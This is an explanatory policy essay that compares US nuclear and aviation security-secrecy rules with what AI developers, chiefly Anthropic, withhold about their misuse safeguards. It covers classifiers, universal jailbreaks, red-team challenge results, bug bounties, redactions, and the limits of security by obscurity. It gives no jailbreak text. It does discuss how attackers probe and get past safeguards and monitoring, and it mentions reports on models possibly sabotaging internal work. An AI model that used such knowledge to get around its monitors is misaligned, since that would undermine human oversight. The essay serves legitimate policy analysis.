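# Do Nuclear and Aviation Secrecy Rules Fit Information About AI Safeguards?

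## How do the nuclear and aviation secrecy rules work?

In the United States, two sets of federal rules keep certain unclassified security information from the public. Safeguards Information (SGI) is information about the physical security of US nuclear facilities and materials, such as guard plans, alarm layouts and lock combinations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, administers the SGI rules. Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is information about transport security that would harm it if released. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, makes the final decision on what counts as SSI. Each set of rules is a secrecy regime, a legal system that determines which information is protected, who may see it, how its holders must handle it and what happens after a disclosure.

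Companies that develop AI models also keep some security details unpublished. To prevent misuse, they train their models to refuse some requests, use smaller AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous questions or answers, monitor accounts, and limit who gets access. A developer that explained exactly how these safeguards work and where they fail might help the people it wants to stop. Nuclear operators and airlines faced the same problem decades ago, and some policy proposals would have governments treat advanced AI much as they treat nuclear material, so the nuclear and aviation secrecy rules are an obvious place to look for a precedent. Whether those rules fit AI depends on details that few people outside the two industries know.

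The word "safeguards" has a better-known meaning in nuclear policy, separate from its use in Safeguards Information (SGI). International safeguards are the checks by which inspectors, chiefly from the International Atomic Energy Agency, account for a country's nuclear material and make sure that nobody diverts it into weapons. Congress used the word in that sense in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the exchange of secret atomic data with other nations until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed (Counsel Stack, *Policy of Commission*). SGI concerns fences, guards, alarms and locks, and how a thief or saboteur might get past them. Congress also included in SGI some procedures for controlling and accounting for material, where they serve its physical protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds other accounting information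 under a different rule and, according to its *Information Security* page, treats it like commercial or financial information.

### Safeguards Information

The legal basis for SGI dates from 30 June 1980, when Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of information that specifically identifies a licensee's or an applicant's detailed security measures. (A licensee is a company or institution with an NRC licence to run a reactor or hold nuclear material.) These measures protect plutonium and enriched uranium, significant quantities of other radioactive material, and the equipment on which a plant's safety depends. The location of that equipment is also protected information.

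The information must be detailed, and the NRC must also determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly harm public health and safety or national defence by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. A document that would only embarrass a plant operator fails this test, however detailed it is.

Congress also attached conditions to the power. The NRC may apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the information. It may not use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, and it may not withhold anything under section 147 from the responsible committees of Congress. Courts can review a decision that the section applies, through the procedure in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records. Whenever the NRC issues a regulation or order under the section, it must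 report to Congress what type of information it means to protect, why disclosure would be dangerous and why a milder restriction would not be enough. Until May 2000 it also had to report to Congress every quarter on how it was applying the rules.

The NRC lists the protected information in section 73.22 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the government's compilation of agency rules. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the Code's continuously updated online edition (the eCFR), covers the security plan for a whole site, alarm wiring, duress codes, patrol schedules, lock combinations, guard training plans, the size and weapons of response forces, and the document that describes the attackers a plant must be ready to face. A second group of entries covers material in transit. Site drawings and alarm layouts count only where they show features "not easily discernible by members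 of the public", so a map of hidden sensors would be protected but a drawing of a fence visible from the road would not.

Any part of an inspection report or audit that reveals an uncorrected defect in a security system is SGI. Once the licensee has corrected the defect, disclosure depends on an assessment that must consider, among other things, the effect on other licensees with similar systems, because their plants may still have the same defect. The NRC may go further and treat a vulnerability that nothing yet compensates for as classified information, depending on its nature and consequences, even if the facility itself is not classified.

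#### Who may see it, and how they must keep it

Nobody may see SGI without a need to know. Under the eCFR's *Definitions* section for the same rules, this means, for people at work, that someone responsible for protecting the information has judged it necessary for the recipient's job. The recipient must also pass a background check to establish that they are trustworthy and reliable. It includes an FBI criminal-history check based on fingerprints and covers at least employment, education and personal references. The NRC exempts some groups from these checks. Its *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the rule that gave the regime most of its present form, lists officials who plan for security and respond to incidents, members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC had concluded that fingerprinting them would delay inspections and emergency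 communication, and could strain relations with its counterparts abroad.

Outsiders have one other way to obtain SGI, which is to take part in an NRC hearing. A participant can obtain it if it is necessary for arguing or deciding a specific point and the participant has the knowledge or training to use it. The originator of the information decides whether these conditions are met, or NRC staff do if they also hold a copy, and the hearing's presiding officer settles disputes. This gives a critic of a plant some chance of seeing the evidence without it becoming public.

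The handling rules were written mainly for paper documents. Holders must keep unattended SGI in a locked security container: a steel filing cabinet with a locking bar and an approved padlock inside a controlled area, a government-approved security cabinet, or a bank safe-deposit box. When they mail it, they must seal it in two envelopes, with nothing on the outer one to indicate the contents. They may process it on a computer only if no unauthorised person can reach that machine through a network, unless the NRC approves another system. They must destroy documents they no longer need, and the NRC accepts shredded pieces up to a quarter of an inch wide. The NRC says these rules are closer to those for Confidential information, the lowest level of classified secrets, than to those for other unclassified material.

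The NRC has a category of SGI with lighter rules, for information whose disclosure would do less harm. It introduced the category in some of the orders that began extending SGI duties to more licensees after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling* section now applies it to non-power reactors (the kind that universities use for research) with smaller or less dangerous holdings of nuclear material. Staff may store these documents in a locked file drawer, process them on an ordinary computer at the licensee's facility if a password or encryption protects the file, and send encrypted files over a network. The conditions for access are the same as for other SGI, including fingerprinting.

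The duty to protect SGI extends well beyond licensees. Section 73.21, the general provision in the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information* rules, covers any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI, and the NRC can impose further requirements on any such person by order. Whether those verbs cover someone who works out a detail alone is a separate legal question. The duty still applies to former employees. Anyone who breaks the regulations, licensee or not, faces civil penalties, and a wilful violation is a felony punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both.

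Information must lose its SGI status once it no longer meets the criteria, but the holder cannot make that decision alone. The NRC must make or approve it, or the person who made the original determination must take part. Whoever lifts the protection must also check that the document would not reveal SGI when combined with other, unprotected information. The NRC sets no regular date for reviewing old material. Only shipment schedules lose protection after a fixed period, which is 10 days after the last shipment in a series, or two days after a shipment arrives in the lighter tier. Holders in the lighter tier may also drop the protection as soon as a shipment departs if it is what the NRC calls "inherently self-disclosing", for instance because of heavy news coverage.

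#### A guard plan, from drafting to destruction

A plan for deploying guards at a power reactor might give their posts, patrol times and weapons, and how long reinforcements take to arrive. Several entries in section 73.22 apply to such a plan, because the section lists patrol schedules, responses to attacks, and the size, armament and arrival times of response forces.

Security staff write the plan on a stand-alone computer. A person authorised to determine that it contains protected information puts their name, title and organisation on the first page, with the date and a warning about civil and criminal sanctions. Staff mark every page at the top and bottom. A shift supervisor who needs the plan and has passed the checks can read it, but must keep it under control or lock it up. It need not be locked up in an alarm station or a room that authorised people occupy continuously. Local police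 who would respond to an attack can have the parts they need, because the NRC presumes that their procedures for protecting information are adequate.

Suppose an NRC inspector then finds a gap between patrols. The part of the inspection report that describes the gap is also SGI, at least until the licensee closes the gap. When the licensee later rewrites the whole plan, the old version does not become public just because it is out of date. If the new plan keeps most of the same posts and timings, the old one still meets the harm test and will probably be shredded.

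Some of these rules may change. In June 2026, in response to an executive order on reforming the agency, the NRC proposed a general revision of its security regulations, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which also covers organisations that handle safeguards information. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said in its announcement that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, the NRC wants to replace prescriptive rules, including those on information handling, with criteria based on performance and risk. As of mid-July 2026, section 73.22 had not been amended since March 2023.

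### Sensitive Security Information

SSI is the older of the two categories. TSA's *SSI Training for Law Enforcement* (2024) traces it to the hijackings of the early 1970s. Congress passed the Air Transportation Security Act in 1974 and required the Federal Aviation Administration to write a regulation for sharing sensitive information with airlines and airports, which the agency published in 1976. The original purpose was to let the government tell private companies things that it did not want the public to know. After September 2001, the category grew to cover every mode of transport.

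TSA's present authority to protect sensitive security information (SSI) comes from section 114(r) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, according to TSA's *Sensitive Security Information Threat Assessments*. The regulation is part 1520 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Transportation has a parallel rule in part 15, and its definition of SSI, as given in the National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for SSI, differs little from TSA's. In August 2026, the contents list in the eCFR's *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* showed the same ten sections in part 1520 as the reprint that TSA distributes, *49 CFR 1520*.

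Section 1520.5 defines SSI as information obtained or developed during security activities, including research, if TSA has determined that disclosing it would invade someone's privacy without justification, reveal trade secrets or confidential information, or be detrimental to transportation security. TSA relies mainly on the last of these grounds, according to its *Sensitive Security Information* page.

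The definition of SSI has sixteen categories. The first fifteen are security programmes and contingency plans, security directives, circulars about threats, performance specifications for detection equipment, vulnerability assessments, details of inspections and investigations, threat information, specific security measures, screening procedures and test results, training materials, the names of certain staff such as air marshals, lists of critical assets, the security of government data systems, confidential business information, and research results. The sixteenth covers anything else that TSA determines to be SSI, and only the TSA Administrator or a delegate may use it.

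The regulation applies to "covered persons". These include airport and aircraft operators, shipowners (including foreign ones, if US or international law requires them to have a security plan), port facilities, airline reservation systems, researchers on work that the government funds or approves, and trade associations that have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Their employees and contractors are also covered, even after they leave, as are applicants for those jobs. Anyone else who receives SSI because they need it becomes a covered person too, but journalists do not qualify.

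A covered person may pass SSI only to another covered person with a need to know. Under the regulation, people have a need to know if they carry out, supervise or train for transport-security work, give a covered person technical or legal advice on security requirements, or represent one in a proceeding about them. Unlike with SGI, TSA may require a background check for access but does not have to. Storage rules are also looser. A locked desk or room is enough, TSA prescribes no type of lock, and it recommends passwords and encrypted e-mail but does not require them. Penalties are lighter too. The regulation provides for civil penalties, orders to retrieve leaked information, and discipline of federal employees, but no criminal penalties. TSA puts the civil penalties at up to tens of thousands of dollars per offence.

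#### How TSA decides

Any covered person may mark a record as SSI. TSA tells them to do so only if the information relates to transport security and not merely to safety, its release would be detrimental, and it falls into one of the sixteen categories. Fire evacuation plans and construction plans therefore do not qualify. TSA acknowledges that people may mark too much, and its SSI Program office makes the final decision on what counts as SSI, in companies' records as well as the government's. The office also removes protected passages from records before their release under FOIA or state open-records laws.

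"Detrimental" is a vague word, and in 2005 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that TSA had no guidance beyond the regulation on what constituted SSI or who could designate it. The training slides now offer some guidance. They suggest imagining an adversary planning an attack and asking how useful the information would be to terrorists, how detailed it is, whether the Department of Homeland Security (TSA's parent department) has officially released it, whether it is obvious, and whether it is current. The same five questions appear in TSA's *SSI Training for Aviation Stakeholders* (2022).

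The questions on obviousness and currency matter most for information that outsiders can see for themselves or that changes often. But they are prompts for trainees, and the regulation has no equivalent of "Is it obvious?" It has something close to the currency question, since TSA or the Coast Guard may determine in writing that a record no longer meets the definition, though neither is required to check. The regulation also sets one time limit. For inspections that TSA carries out, the agency withholds the airport's name and the nature of a violation for 12 months and then releases them, but it never releases the specific gate or other location at the airport.

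#### A detector specification, from vendor to airport

A performance specification for a checkpoint detector might state how small a quantity of a given explosive the machine must find, and how often. The regulation explicitly lists such specifications as sensitive security information (SSI), along with descriptions of test objects and test procedures, for any device used to detect weapons or explosives under federal transport-security requirements. Results from testing the machine fall under the separate category for screening information. The machine's location is SSI only if TSA has specifically determined that it is, which is sensible because passengers can see the machine.

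The manufacturer's engineers need the specification to do their work, so they become covered persons when they receive it. They may not redistribute it, and they receive only the information their job requires. For example, TSA says a screening equipment vendor does not need air marshals' flight schedules. Every page carries the SSI header and a fixed warning at the foot, even if only one sentence in fifty pages is sensitive. If a reporter requests the document from the airport under a state open-records law, the airport must refer the request to TSA. TSA's regulation overrides any conflicting state law, and TSA can release a version with the SSI removed.

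When TSA replaces the detector, the specification is no longer current, which is a reason to release it. But its SSI status does not expire automatically, and lasts until someone at the agency decides otherwise in writing. Caution is reasonable because the specification describes every machine of that model, whereas a guard plan describes one plant. It remains useful to an attacker as long as any checkpoint still uses one of those machines.

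### What the drafters assumed

Both regimes developed around plants, ships and airports. They share five assumptions, some stated in the legal text and others inferred from how the rules operate.

- An identified holder answers to a regulator. This is in the text. Congress tied SGI to the measures of a licensee or applicant, and TSA lists its covered persons by type. The NRC's phrase about anyone who "acquires" SGI goes wider, but it follows information that began with a party the NRC regulates.
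- Only a small group needs the information. Need to know is in the text of both regimes. That the group is small is an inference, and a much safer one for a reactor's guard plan than for SSI, which can reach the staff of whole industries.
- The details belong to a place or a device. The text mostly bears this out: the NRC's list speaks repeatedly of sites, facilities and shipments, and TSA's of equipment, airports and vessels. Threat information and security directives are exceptions on the aviation side.
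- The details change slowly. This is an inference, from the page-by-page markings, the named official behind each SGI determination and the absence of any scheduled review. The aviation evidence is mixed. TSA's training slides say that SSI can include firewall rules, passwords and software patch levels, which may change within days, and the regulation handles them exactly as it handles an airport's security plan.
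- Discovery from outside is costly or risky. This too is an inference. Neither regime mentions the cost of finding something out, but the NRC's exclusion of what the public can easily discern, and TSA's question about obviousness, make sense only if most of what remains is hard to see. Someone who wants to learn a plant's patrol times without the plan has to watch the plant, and its guards may notice.

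## What is AI safeguard information, and what do developers withhold?

An AI company's closest equivalent to a guard plan is its knowledge of how it stops people from misusing its models. AI safeguard information is the unpublished part of that knowledge: how each safeguard works, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes long reports on its safeguards and marks many of the places where it has cut text, so outsiders can see roughly what it withholds. Other companies are harder to study. According to The Next Web's news article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That claim comes from a single outlet, and OpenAI or Google may well make different choices about what to keep secret.

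### The layers around a deployed model

Anthropic sorts its models into two levels of protection, which it calls AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 is for models that might give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a chemical or biological weapon. When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, ASL-3 covered Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2.

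An ASL-3 model asked for help with a biological weapon will probably refuse, but refusal training, the oldest layer of safeguards, is weak on its own. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests. Anthropic wrote that many effective universal jailbreaks are public and will defeat the refusals of most current models unless classifiers also protect those models.

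The next layer is classifiers, which read the request and the answer during the conversation. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes its classifiers as language models. They have to keep pace with the conversation, and the ones on Anthropic's public service are smaller than those in its earlier public tests. Developers also have to decide how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also blocks more biology students with legitimate questions. Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms in the deployed system than in the test system, and it warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the test results implied.

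Other classifiers can review conversations afterward, when nobody is waiting for an answer and a more powerful system is practical. In May 2025 this was part of the company's plan for spotting jailbreaks in use. By February 2026 the company had lowered the priority of this work because the results were not actionable enough.

A developer can also act against the accounts of people it catches breaking its rules. Anthropic does so, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

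Some people have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic lets them use its models without the classifiers after staff have checked their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who show that they need one. This resembles the need-to-know rule in the nuclear and aviation regimes, except that it controls the use of a model rather than access to a document.

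Another version, Claude Gov, runs on US government networks for secret and top-secret work. All its users must have security clearances, and Anthropic does not require classifiers there or currently monitor how people use it. The company relies on the government's vetting instead, so an existing secrecy regime partly serves as an AI safeguard.

These layers are of little use if the developer doesn't notice when one fails. Anthropic therefore runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack its classifiers. The top reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $26,000 in May 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, and more than 100 people have taken part in an average month. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they work on eight set questions about biology. The company also hires firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially those of exempt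 customers. It decides how to respond to a jailbreak by weighing how widely known it is, how well it works, what a repair would cost and how much the repair would annoy ordinary users.

### Which details stay private

Each layer produces its own information, and the developer treats some kinds as much more sensitive than others. The table lists the main kinds that appear in Anthropic's reports and enforcement data. The entries on who holds each kind are partly inference.

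| Kind of information | Who holds it | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: which topics and uses the classifiers should block | The developer, and outside specialists who advised on the threats | A general description |
| Thresholds: how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it | The developer | Comparisons, such as a lower target for false alarms than in an earlier test |
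| Training data for the classifiers | The developer | The general method, in a research paper |
| Results of test attacks | The developer and the testers | Summary figures and their limitations |
| Known weaknesses | The developer, whoever found them, and perhaps buyers on a black market | That they exist and how repairs are going; fuller accounts of some failures after repair |
| Response procedures | The developer | The factors it weighs and the time a repair usually takes |
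| Signals that lead to action against an account | The developer | Totals and selected cases |
| Vetting for exemptions | The developer; applicants know what it asked them | Approximate numbers and general criteria, with some text redacted |

Anthropic reported 12,614 cases of child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026 that it had found by matching files against known ones, and another 2,018 that a classifier had identified as new. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes selected cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These disclosures show how often the company acts and what some offenders were doing, but the totals don't reveal what gave the offenders away, which someone trying to avoid detection would want to know.

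The company has been much more open about test attacks. In a public challenge, it asked people to get past an early version of its classifiers and extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. The company estimates that the four needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak that extracted as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the questions.

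Anthropic published these numbers along with reasons to discount them: the challenge tested a different classifier from the one it later deployed, some questions are easier to get answered than others, and attackers will learn. It also published a table of scores that lets readers check its summary, which said that unguarded models consistently scored much higher for detail than the answers people had obtained with jailbreaks. The table supports this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Readers could not have seen that exception if Anthropic had published only the summary.

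Anthropic has been more open about its defences than nuclear operators could be about theirs. It has told the public that it can often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak within one to ten days, whereas the NRC's list of protected information includes how long armed reinforcements take to reach a plant. In February 2026 Anthropic added that repairs had taken longer than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the most recent jailbreak its testers had found, which it did not describe. Withholding that description is probably close to the nuclear rule on uncorrected defects.

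From May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could see what the classifiers would have caught. Since the repair, the two approaches differ again.

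The company then had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate test attacks. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic published all this in its second risk report on 14 August 2026, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

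One of its reasons for publishing was to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. Under the NRC's rule, one reason to withhold information about a repaired defect is that similar plants may still have it. But the NRC regulates all those plants and can warn them privately. For an AI developer, publication may be the simplest way to warn competitors, including those it has no dealings with.

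### What Anthropic has cut

Some kinds of information never reach the public reports, and others reach them with holes. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave a reason for most of the cuts it marked. In the chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, it cited "public safety considerations" at seven points. These cuts fall in passages on:

- how staff vet people who ask for exemptions, and how many smaller customers have one;
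- the criteria for judging whether an organisation's work could increase the risk of harm;
- the bug bounty and the search for jailbreaks on black markets;
- how far jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers;
- what might happen if a thief copied a model and made it widely available.

The company also removed a whole section of the same chapter and a whole appendix for this reason. The contents list skips the missing section, going from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9.

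Anthropic gives no reason for two other cuts in that chapter. The first is an item in the list of changes it had made to its safeguards since 2025. The second, which matters more, is in a list of eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, with an argument about each. Anthropic based its conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible" partly on this list, but the seventh entry in the public version is just the word "redacted". Readers can weigh the arguments about the other seven routes, but cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld this one because it would help attackers or for some other reason.

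The August 2026 report also contains large cuts. It lists ten measures that protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. Caveats on six of the ten are missing, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog post about the report, and the company does not identify the six. The February report listed the same ten measures and marked a cut on only one, the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Of everything the company withholds, this material is the most like a nuclear guard plan because it describes how particular people and machines protect a valuable object, and no customer sees any of it by using a model.

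Anthropic also removed an entire incident from the August report, as The Next Web describes. Before publication, the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The check took 24 minutes. In the output, which Anthropic published, the model rated the missing incident among the most informative about how well the company's models behave, and wrote that Anthropic could have included a more abstract account. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail, neither of which was about the redaction.

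This is weak evidence that the cut was wrong, because the reviewer was a Claude model judging Anthropic's account of Claude models, and nobody outside the company can compare its opinion with the incident. But it does raise the question of whether the whole incident had to be cut, since a summary without the technical details might have given the public most of the information it needed.

Black bars and gaps in the numbering show readers where something is missing, but a company can also omit material without marking the omission. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because the company disclosed alarming things it had no duty to disclose. He added that his favourable view presumed the company was not silently omitting the worst of them.

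### Misuse and money

Anthropic has given different reasons for cutting material from different reports. The notice at the front of the May 2025 safeguards report lists three kinds of removed material: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether one of its models might sabotage work inside the company. The company said it cut some text because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and some because publishing it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic gave nearly the same two reasons in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

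The two reasons protect largely different interests. Keeping a passage secret because it would help someone build a weapon serves the public, whoever wrote it, while keeping one secret because it would help a competitor train a better model mostly serves the company. Both sabotage reports put the reasons in one notice, joined by "or", so a reader cannot tell from the notice which applies to a particular gap. Both could apply at once, since details of a cheaper way to run classifiers might help an attacker looking for weak points as well as a rival looking for savings.

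Anthropic's February 2026 risk report labels some redactions as protecting public safety and others as "intellectual property protection", and one of the latter falls in the middle of a safety argument. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, closely enough for experience with the older model to be informative about the newer one. The company stated that the two differed moderately in several ways, but that the differences were small enough to rule out dramatic changes in ability or reasoning. Because it redacted text at that point, readers have to trust its judgment that the models are alike.

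SGI would not cover a cut like that, because its harm test does not consider a company's competitive position. SSI is broader, because its definition includes trade secrets. An AI rule that copied the aviation definition could therefore turn commercial secrets into security secrets by law, while one that copied the nuclear definition would leave companies to protect their commercial secrets by other means. Neither regime protects an analysis because it is unfinished.

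The nuclear test for withholding information on safety grounds is also stricter, because it requires a significant increase in the danger. The misuse ground in Anthropic's two sabotage reports requires only that publication would directly increase the risk, by any amount. Anthropic weighs the benefit to the public only when it withholds information for commercial reasons. Its staff may well apply a stricter standard than the notice sets, since they published the 50-hour average and the repair times, both of which an attacker could use for planning. But outsiders cannot hold them to a standard that the notice doesn't state.

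Anthropic applies these grounds itself. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a section on publication and redactions. The company sometimes shows redacted text to outsiders. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked from a version of the February report with five passages that the public cannot read. Nuclear operators and airlines also mark their own documents, but they apply a regulator's criteria.

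rud.is reports that Anthropic described some weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted August report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. One of Anthropic's concerns may therefore be that a future model will read about them. The nuclear and aviation rules, which include background checks and locked cabinets, address only human readers.

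## When does hiding the details of a defence help the defender?

Computer security specialists tend to distrust secret defences, an attitude they trace to a rule about military ciphers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (approximate translation from Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Users still keep secret the key, the short piece of information that unlocks their messages, but the system must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything else. An army can change a key far faster than it can redesign every cipher machine in the field.

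Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but they need not publish it. Hall and colleagues, who ask what AI developers can learn from computer security, accept that hiding the workings of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because an attacker must first find out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it gives a false sense of security and, over time, tends to weaken designs by keeping outside critics away.

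Hiding a nuclear plant's patrol times is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the plant also has barriers, alarms and armed guards that would stop an attacker who knew the times. AI classifiers are harder to judge. A developer can change a blocking threshold fairly easily, as an army changes a cipher key, but what the classifier learned in training is more like the cipher machine, which Kerckhoffs said should not need to be secret. If anyone who fully knew what the classifier had learned could reliably get past it, the developer is relying on secrecy more than Kerckhoffs would have allowed.

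### Pits and cameras

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of his model, the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain why soldiers value secrecy and cryptographers don't. He imagines a pit on a path, covered with leaves. The first trespasser probably falls in. But if he survives, or his friends see him fall, they will walk around it next time.

According to the draft, the usefulness of hiding depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attack, and how well they pass on what they learn. Swire thought all three came down to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. His example shows that it also matters how well the trap works on a newcomer and whether the defender can change it. If the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, knowing where the pits were last week doesn't help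 attackers.

A hidden camera is different because it does not reveal itself when it works, so burglars can walk past it many times and learn nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. Swire concluded that surveillance keeps more of its value under repeated attack than other defences do.

Most computer defences behave like the pit. An army risks lives when it attacks a walled city, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from anywhere in the world. When Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. He also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. That would deter someone with only one copy, but someone with many copies can try all twelve and post the answer online, as video game players do with cheats.

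An attack on a nuclear plant's guards is much closer to a first attack, since the attackers are unlikely to get a second try. A user looking for a jailbreak is closer to Swire's hacker, because the user can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. Reviewing conversations afterwards is closer to the camera, at least until the developer closes an account, which gives the user a clue.

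In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program is on someone else's system. People use most commercial AI models this way, so the developer can limit requests or ban a user, although a determined user may open another account.

Swire's 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases into a two-by-two table by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's entry on the article. In the military case, disclosure helps attackers and does little for defenders. In the open source case, it mostly helps defenders, because outsiders find and repair flaws. In the information sharing case, it helps both sides a lot, and in the public domain case,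 it does little for either.

His 2001 draft concluded that security clearances and classification were generally unsuitable for civilian computer security. One practical reason was that if a flaw affects software on millions of desktops, the maker cannot tell everyone who has to repair it without also telling hackers. This reason hardly applies to an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can repair it for every user without telling any of them.

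Swire's model needs an estimate of how fast attackers learn. The security specialist Shostack (2004) argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that this speed is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. Defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions because they assume that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that the speed was often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear area where secrecy is essential.

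### Is it worth finding flaws?

Swire assumed that openness often leads to better defences. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether it did for ordinary software. He imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw and can either tell the vendor, who then publishes it with a fix, or keep quiet. Publication leads to a known cost, C_pub, from attacks on people who are slow to install the fix. Silence costs nothing unless a criminal finds the same flaw, with probability p_r. In that case there is a period of private attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publication therefore reduces the expected cost only if

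p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private attacks would add a quarter to the harm from public ones, for example, publication is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

Rescorla then looked for evidence that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which would imply that criminals were likely to find the same ones. He estimated the age of 1,391 flaws from a public database and also examined four operating systems separately. He mostly found no significant decline in the rate of discovery. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, finding half the flaws would take about two and a half years by one of his estimates and three and a half by another. He concluded that there was little evidence that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort.

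On a mailing list in June 2004, another participant disputed the premise, saying that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) predicted that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system would run down. With more data, he later found that the decline started later and was slower than he had predicted.

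Rescorla's result also depends on slow repairs, and he said that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. In a footnote, he suggested that finding flaws might be worthwhile if the vendor repaired them without announcing it, although he mentioned rumours that hackers study patches to discover what they fix. An AI developer can make unannounced repairs on its own servers, where hackers have no patch to study and can see only that a jailbreak has stopped working. His argument against publishing flaws is therefore not a reason to avoid paying people to look for jailbreaks.

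### Why AI may differ from software

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against borrowing their views on openness from computer security. OpenAI had delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and critics had replied with arguments about software flaws.

Their framework covers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders could do anything with it. Software vendors can often use it to write a patch in weeks and distribute it over the internet. Master-key systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering knowledge is even less useful to defenders, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does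 not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses exploited by AI misuse would often be hard to fix because they are ordinary social habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and society cannot patch people's trust in a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

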